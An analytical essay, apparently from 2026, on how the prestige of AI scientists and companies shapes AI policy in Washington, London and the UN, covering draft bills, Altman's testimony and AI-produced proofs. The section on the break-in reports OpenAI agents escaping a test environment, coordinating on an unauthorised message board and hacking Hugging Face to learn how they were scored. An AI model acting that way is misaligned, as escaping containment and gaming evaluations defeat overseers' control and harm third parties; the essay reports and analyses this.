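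Some Republicans dismissed the industry's warnings as self-serving. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, complaining of "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. It also reports Rick Scott's view that this is usually why firms ask for rules. This objection has less force against Hinton than against a chief executive. Despite his suspicion of the companies, Cruz took the risk seriously enough to work on a safety bill himself.

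Most Americans were already uneasy about AI, so public opinion better explains why politicians felt safe speaking out than why they did so that week. The approaching election gave candidates a reason to address a popular worry, but it also took them out of Washington before they could vote on anything.

Hinton's prestige probably influenced whom Sanders invited more than it influenced whether senators wanted a briefing. Showing a larger effect would require finding a senator who changed position after hearing Hinton and could say why.

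### What Congress did next

On 29 September, less than two weeks after the laureate's hour-long briefing for senators, the heads of AI companies met Trump at the White House (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Six firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had already said that developers could "self-police" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

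The same day, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar admitted that their talks on a joint bill had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Their draft would have legally required developers to prevent catastrophic harm and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) explained in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws. On 10 September, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Senators were working on the draft by July, so it can't have originated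 with the September briefing.

In October the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. By 4 December there were three more ambitious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

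| Proposal | Who would test the models? | What else is distinctive? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding federal safety standards, and limits on how fast a company's AI may improve |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without a licence |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

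The MONITOR Act resembles the drug approval system Hinton described, and all three proposals include evaluators from outside the company's staff. The resemblance does not show that he influenced the Act, because there were closer precedents. In June an executive order had asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Hashim and colleagues describe the licence as a formal version of what the administration already does. Lawyers had also been proposing an FDA for algorithms since at least 2016.

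The FRONTIER Act allows a more direct comparison, because one version dates from before the briefing and one from after. The mid-September version required developers to publish their own safety frameworks and overrode state laws on AI development for three years. The December version lets the government block a model and leaves stricter state laws in place. The briefing may have made the bill's sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, more ambitious, but in the eleven weeks between versions she also saw further security incidents, more warnings from insiders and an election that gave her party control of Congress from January. Her Republican partner on the first version has not formally joined the second.

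None of these proposals has passed. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, and Hinton had told Congress that it might have only 12 months to act.

### Whom the alarm leaves out

Some AI researchers object that warnings from famous scientists draw attention away from people AI already harms and from the specialists who study those harms. Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, made this argument with several colleagues in reply to the 2023 pause letter. They wanted regulators to address exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. Hinton strengthened the critics' case that May by saying on CNN that concerns like Gebru's were less serious than machines taking over.

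There is good evidence against the claim that warnings about catastrophe distract from AI's immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 participants, reading about catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Struckman and Kupiec's respondents, who had signed the pause letter, worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of large companies as well as extinction. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, several of them about faked images and other harms that had already happened.

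The complaint about expertise is harder to answer. Struckman and Kupiec think that experts' signatures gave the pause letter its credibility, yet only a few public figures, such as Musk and Tegmark, became known for their opinions of it. The speakers at the senators' briefing were a physicist, a computer scientist and an investigator of AI incidents, none of whom had run a drug approval system or a similar one. A former drug regulator could have told the senators which parts of the approval process would suit software that changes every few weeks, and a labour lawyer might have asked about people who lose work to it long before any catastrophe. Newsom's group, which included a former judge as well as Li, had a wider range of skills. Its report covered practical matters such as protecting employees who speak out, which a future whistleblower like Coxon may need.

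## What landmark results have bought AI developers with governments

Hinton and Bengio don't work for an AI developer, so officials can admire their science without having to regulate their employer. Keeping admiration separate from regulation is harder when a company is famous for its own discoveries. Google DeepMind has the longest record of combining scientific prestige with access to government. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has advised British ministers for years and now holds a Nobel Prize.

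### Hassabis and the British government

DeepMind earned its standing in biology through an outside test. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition give teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Independent assessors then compare the teams' predictions with the measurements, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 came far ahead of every other entry. DeepMind later put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, which it runs with a European public research institute. A minister would have been right to conclude from this record that the company did excellent science.

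Hassabis had access to ministers before he won the Nobel Prize, possibly because of his earlier results. In 2018, two years after a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, the government announced that he would advise its new Office for AI. In March 2020 he attended a meeting of the scientists who were advising ministers on COVID-19. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited him to Downing Street along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, neither of whom had a major scientific prize.

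It is harder to show that Hassabis changed a policy. In October 2023 he said that governments should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, and suggested starting with a body like the UN climate panel. Within two weeks, governments meeting at Bletchley Park agreed to support the scientific report that Bengio now chairs. But other people were proposing such a panel that autumn, and officials had been preparing the summit for months. Hassabis has also proposed an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments have created neither. In December 2024, while in Stockholm to collect his prize, he called for strong regulation but said that governments had to design it well, which the speed of the technology made hard.

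The best-documented result of the relationship is a research agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Hassabis and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, agreed that British scientists would get priority access to the company's scientific AI models, and that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, would get priority access to its most advanced models. The agreement lasts three years, has no legal force, and gives Google no advantage in bidding for public contracts. The institute had already worked with the company on testing for two years, according to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

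Prestige may have helped, but Britain had signed similar agreements earlier that year with Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which was led by a laureate. Kwak's account of cultural capture implies that an admired developer should get more than its rich rivals, but ministers treated the three companies much alike. Ministers also had an economic reason to sign, because Google had committed £5 billion to Britain earlier in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

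The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for companies making the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the time Kendall and Hassabis signed. In August, four months before the signing, 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking a safety pledge by releasing a model without promptly publishing full details of its tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Ministers were also courting American investment and a technology deal with Washington, so although the agreement looks like deference, admiration for Hassabis may have had little to do with it.

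The Information Commissioner, an independent British regulator whose job was to enforce the law rather than attract investment, had been less accommodating. In 2015 a London hospital trust began giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. In 2017, a year after DeepMind's win at Go, the Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. The Commissioner didn't fine the trust and made no ruling against DeepMind.

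Hassabis also speaks for Google. Four months after the Academy announced his Nobel, he co-wrote the post explaining new company principles that no longer ruled out using AI for weapons. He may sincerely believe that democracies should lead in AI, but his prize for predicting protein shapes isn't evidence that they should.

### What senators asked Sam Altman

Altman is not a scientist, and his standing in Washington came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six months before he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Senators still treated him as an expert on both how AI works and how to regulate it. Dick Durbin called the hearing historic because he could not recall large companies coming to senators to "plead with us to regulate them" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, official transcript). He also doubted that Congress could respond quickly and with enough expertise.

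John Kennedy, who three years later tried to pass a bill on shutting down dangerous AI, asked each witness what rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself to other computers, and audits by independent experts. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer these rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied, to laughter. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else was qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations.

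Altman described strict rules, under which an outside agency would have set the standard and could have refused a licence. But he also offered to supply a list of the abilities worth testing for and the names of people who could run the system. If Congress had accepted both offers, OpenAI would have influenced the standard and the choice of regulator under a law that looked independent of the company.

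The senators did not defer to every company. Lindsey Graham described a licensing body like the one that oversees nuclear power plants, and Altman agreed with him. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency, and Graham told her he could not understand why. Gary Marcus, a professor who criticised the industry, also supported an agency and suggested safety reviews like those for new medicines. Altman may have impressed senators partly because he asked for what they already wanted.

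Congress never created the agency. Shortly after the hearing, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing their models would be disastrous, reversing the expert opinion he had given legislators in 2023. The technology had changed in between, but so had OpenAI's commercial position and the party in power.

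### How companies influence AI policy

Researchers who study the AI industry's influence on policy rank status below several other sources of that influence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies shape policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
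| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over universities | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Some interviewees' remarks about status closely fit the idea of prestige. One spoke of politicians who wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives dismissed outside experts as out of date and presented "the builders" as the only people who understood AI. But no interviewee suggested that regulators saw themselves as part of the industry, as Kwak thought had happened in finance.

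These counts show which channels the experts thought of, not how much each one changed a law. The channels also overlap, because a famous executive can more easily get a private meeting and set its agenda. The interviews took place before the 2024 Nobel Prizes.

Public comments on proposed rules are easier to measure. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The citations in them suggest that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence. In comments of the same length, universities supplied 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

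Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture regulators through public comments alone. However, many of the businesses they studied don't develop advanced AI, and companies can also use lobbyists, hearings and private meetings. A firm that expects officials to accept its authority may cite few sources, so a short list of sources could be a sign of prestige. The study can't test this because it did not measure how highly officials regarded each firm.

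### Promises and safety frameworks

Companies have influenced AI rules most by writing the first versions themselves. In July 2023 seven developers, including Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. That September Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, and in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. California's law and the EU's code of practice later turned these frameworks into legal instruments.

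| Question | White House commitments, 2023 | Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind, 2025 | Laws built on developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The companies, in talks with officials | Nobody; it contains no safety standard | The company, within topics the law lists |
| Who supplies the evidence? | The company and testers it chooses | The company, and the institute's tests | Mostly the company |
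| Who checks it? | Nobody has a duty to | The institute, as far as the company gives it access | It varies; Illinois will require outside audits |
| Can the authority say no? | No | No | American states can mostly only fine; the European Commission can withdraw a model from the market |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. On average, companies earned only about half the available points overall, and 17% for protecting their models from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders couldn't tell, and no official had the power to make them explain.

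Legislators may have used companies' own frameworks in laws because they were available, rather than out of deference to the companies' prestige. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs when no government had an alternative, and a legislator with a few months to draft a bill will usually start from an existing document. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 also had the advantage of writing first. A public agency then made their rules stricter, whereas most American states have let the AI companies set the standard.

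### Proofs as credentials

AI developers gained a new kind of credential in 2026. On 26 October OpenAI published an AI-produced proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations for the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from a mathematics foundation. On the same day OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That proof also settled two other central conjectures, including one about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which mathematicians had solved in three dimensions only the year before.

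Nobody has to trust OpenAI to accept these results, because a computer program can check each step of the proofs. People still have to judge how a proof relates to earlier work. Five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human research it relied on. As in Merton's account of scientific credit, a famous name was attracting credit that belonged partly to less famous ones, though here the name was a company's. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), so no employee can take the authorship credit to a rival the way John Jumper could take his Nobel.

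Prestigious scientists have also used their standing against the developers. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued that companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said that a solution was only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. The statement came out in September but did not persuade OpenAI to leave famous problems alone, and the company published its two proofs six weeks later. This suggests that a scientific honour gives little direct power over a developer, even within the winner's own subject.

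When a model proves a theorem, regulators get strong evidence of what it can do but almost none that its developer can control it. A computer may be able to check the proof, but no comparable program can check a developer's claim that thousands of AI agents will stay inside a test environment. More impressive mathematics could reasonably worry officials more, because a system that finds arguments experts missed may also find security holes they missed.

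### The break-in and the lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

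California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November, three weeks after it published its two proofs. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

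So scientific achievement did not protect OpenAI from being taken to court, at least in California. It could still have helped elsewhere. A count of lawsuits would miss any state that admiration had kept from investigating, and federal officials were signing a voluntary accord with six AI companies at about the time California issued its subpoena. But the White House also had other reasons to prefer cooperation, such as competition with China.

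The case better shows that even an official who distrusts a company enough to sue it may have to rely on that company to learn how often its systems have failed. According to the complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company then refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

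Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the total would be about

80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which would mean nothing to OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and Bonta also wants an order that the company change its practices. Such an order could amount to a power to say no, but only after the harm and only if a judge agrees.

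Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Publishing that research made the company more believable, but it also gave Bonta evidence. Developers who expect their research to be used against them may publish less, which is a reason for the law to require disclosure rather than rely on developers to volunteer it.

### What the companies knew about cryptography

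By December even the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, was learning about cryptography from AI companies. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA had advised everyone on 2 December to move to those standards at once.

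Accounts conflict over what the agency asked for. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes how the agency disputed these reports on 8 December. The companies announced no pause, but they restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and said they were consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when. The two sides also coordinated their public statements after a week of warnings had rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

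The companies used a scientist's prestige to defend continuing the research. Their statement cited "the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser", who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser won her prize for cryptography, so she is a far better authority on this than a physicist would be. She is most authoritative when she explains that people come to trust a cipher only after experts have tried and failed to break it. Her view of what rival countries will discover, and how soon, depends partly on intelligence that the NSA has and she probably lacks.

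The NSA had faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing strong ciphers and some officials wanted to restrict them. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials settled on a voluntary system in which authors could send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency employed many of the world's best cryptographers and could judge the papers itself. In 2026 it still had the experts, but the companies had the models that made the discoveries. The Atomic Energy Commission never depended on private companies in this way for its knowledge of weapons, because the law gave the government a monopoly.

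If the NSA did ask for a pause, the American agency best able to judge the companies' work was also among the least deferential to them. This fits the theory that governments defer to companies because they depend on them for information, but the national security stakes could explain it equally well. Admiration explains little about the agency's response, since it reportedly wanted both companies to pause just after they had impressed the world's mathematicians.

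### When developers ask for limits

Developers' achievements may add more credibility to their warnings than to their reassurances. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei asked the United Nations Security Council for international safeguards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. At Davos in January, Hassabis had said that a somewhat slower pace would be better, though it would require coordination between developers.

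Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the council the companies were admitting that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. He promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Miliband believed the developers about the danger and concluded that governments should defer to them less. His government had signed the voluntary agreement with Google DeepMind only nine months earlier, but the agreement evidently did not commit Britain to leaving safety to the companies.

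Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, heard the same speakers and rejected any new system of global governance. Both governments had access to the same scientific achievements and warnings, so their reactions must have differed mainly because of what each already wanted. The two executives' achievements are also hard to separate from other reasons to believe them. Their companies would bear much of the cost of strict limits, and the break-in at Hugging Face had made Altman's fear easier to picture. The executives spoke a month before the October proofs, so those proofs can't explain Miliband's reaction.

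A warning can still serve the company that gives it, as Ted Cruz complained. One way to tell whether it does is by the remedy the company proposes. A developer risks more by asking for outside inspectors who could stop its own next model than by asking for a licence its smaller rivals can't afford. Altman's 2023 proposals included both, so they could have been sincere and profitable at the same time.

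### The case for deferring, and who else could judge

The best argument for deferring to AI developers is practical and doesn't depend on awe at their results. Few people understand the newest models, most of those who do work for developers, and a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. Dean Ball, who went on to advise the White House on AI, argued against a central government regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thought such an agency would attract pressure from many groups besides AI companies, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media firms whose work AI threatens. He proposed that governments authorise competing private bodies to certify developers, and that developers who joined would gain protection from some lawsuits.

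Ball is right that a regulator free of AI companies' influence would still be subject to other influences. But private certifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the basic difficulty with any such arrangement: policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

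Deferring to a company's expertise can go wrong even when its technical reputation is excellent, as it did with Boeing. American regulators lacked the staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so they let Boeing's employees certify much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. The regulators did not fully understand a system that could push the plane's nose down, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress responded by tightening supervision of these employees, but it kept the arrangement because the government still needed Boeing's engineers.

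Governments can acquire some of that expertise themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Within weeks of the break-in, METR reconstructed how OpenAI's agents had behaved. These examples don't show that outsiders can keep up with every model, but a regulator can test a system without building it, as CASP's assessors did with AlphaFold. Rules can also change quickly if a law specifies who decides and lets an agency revise the technical limits, as the National Institutes of Health did with gene splicing.

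Independent evaluators need access to models as well as talent, and developers mostly control that access today. Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind gives the institute priority access, but the institute could not use the agreement to regain access if the company withdrew it.
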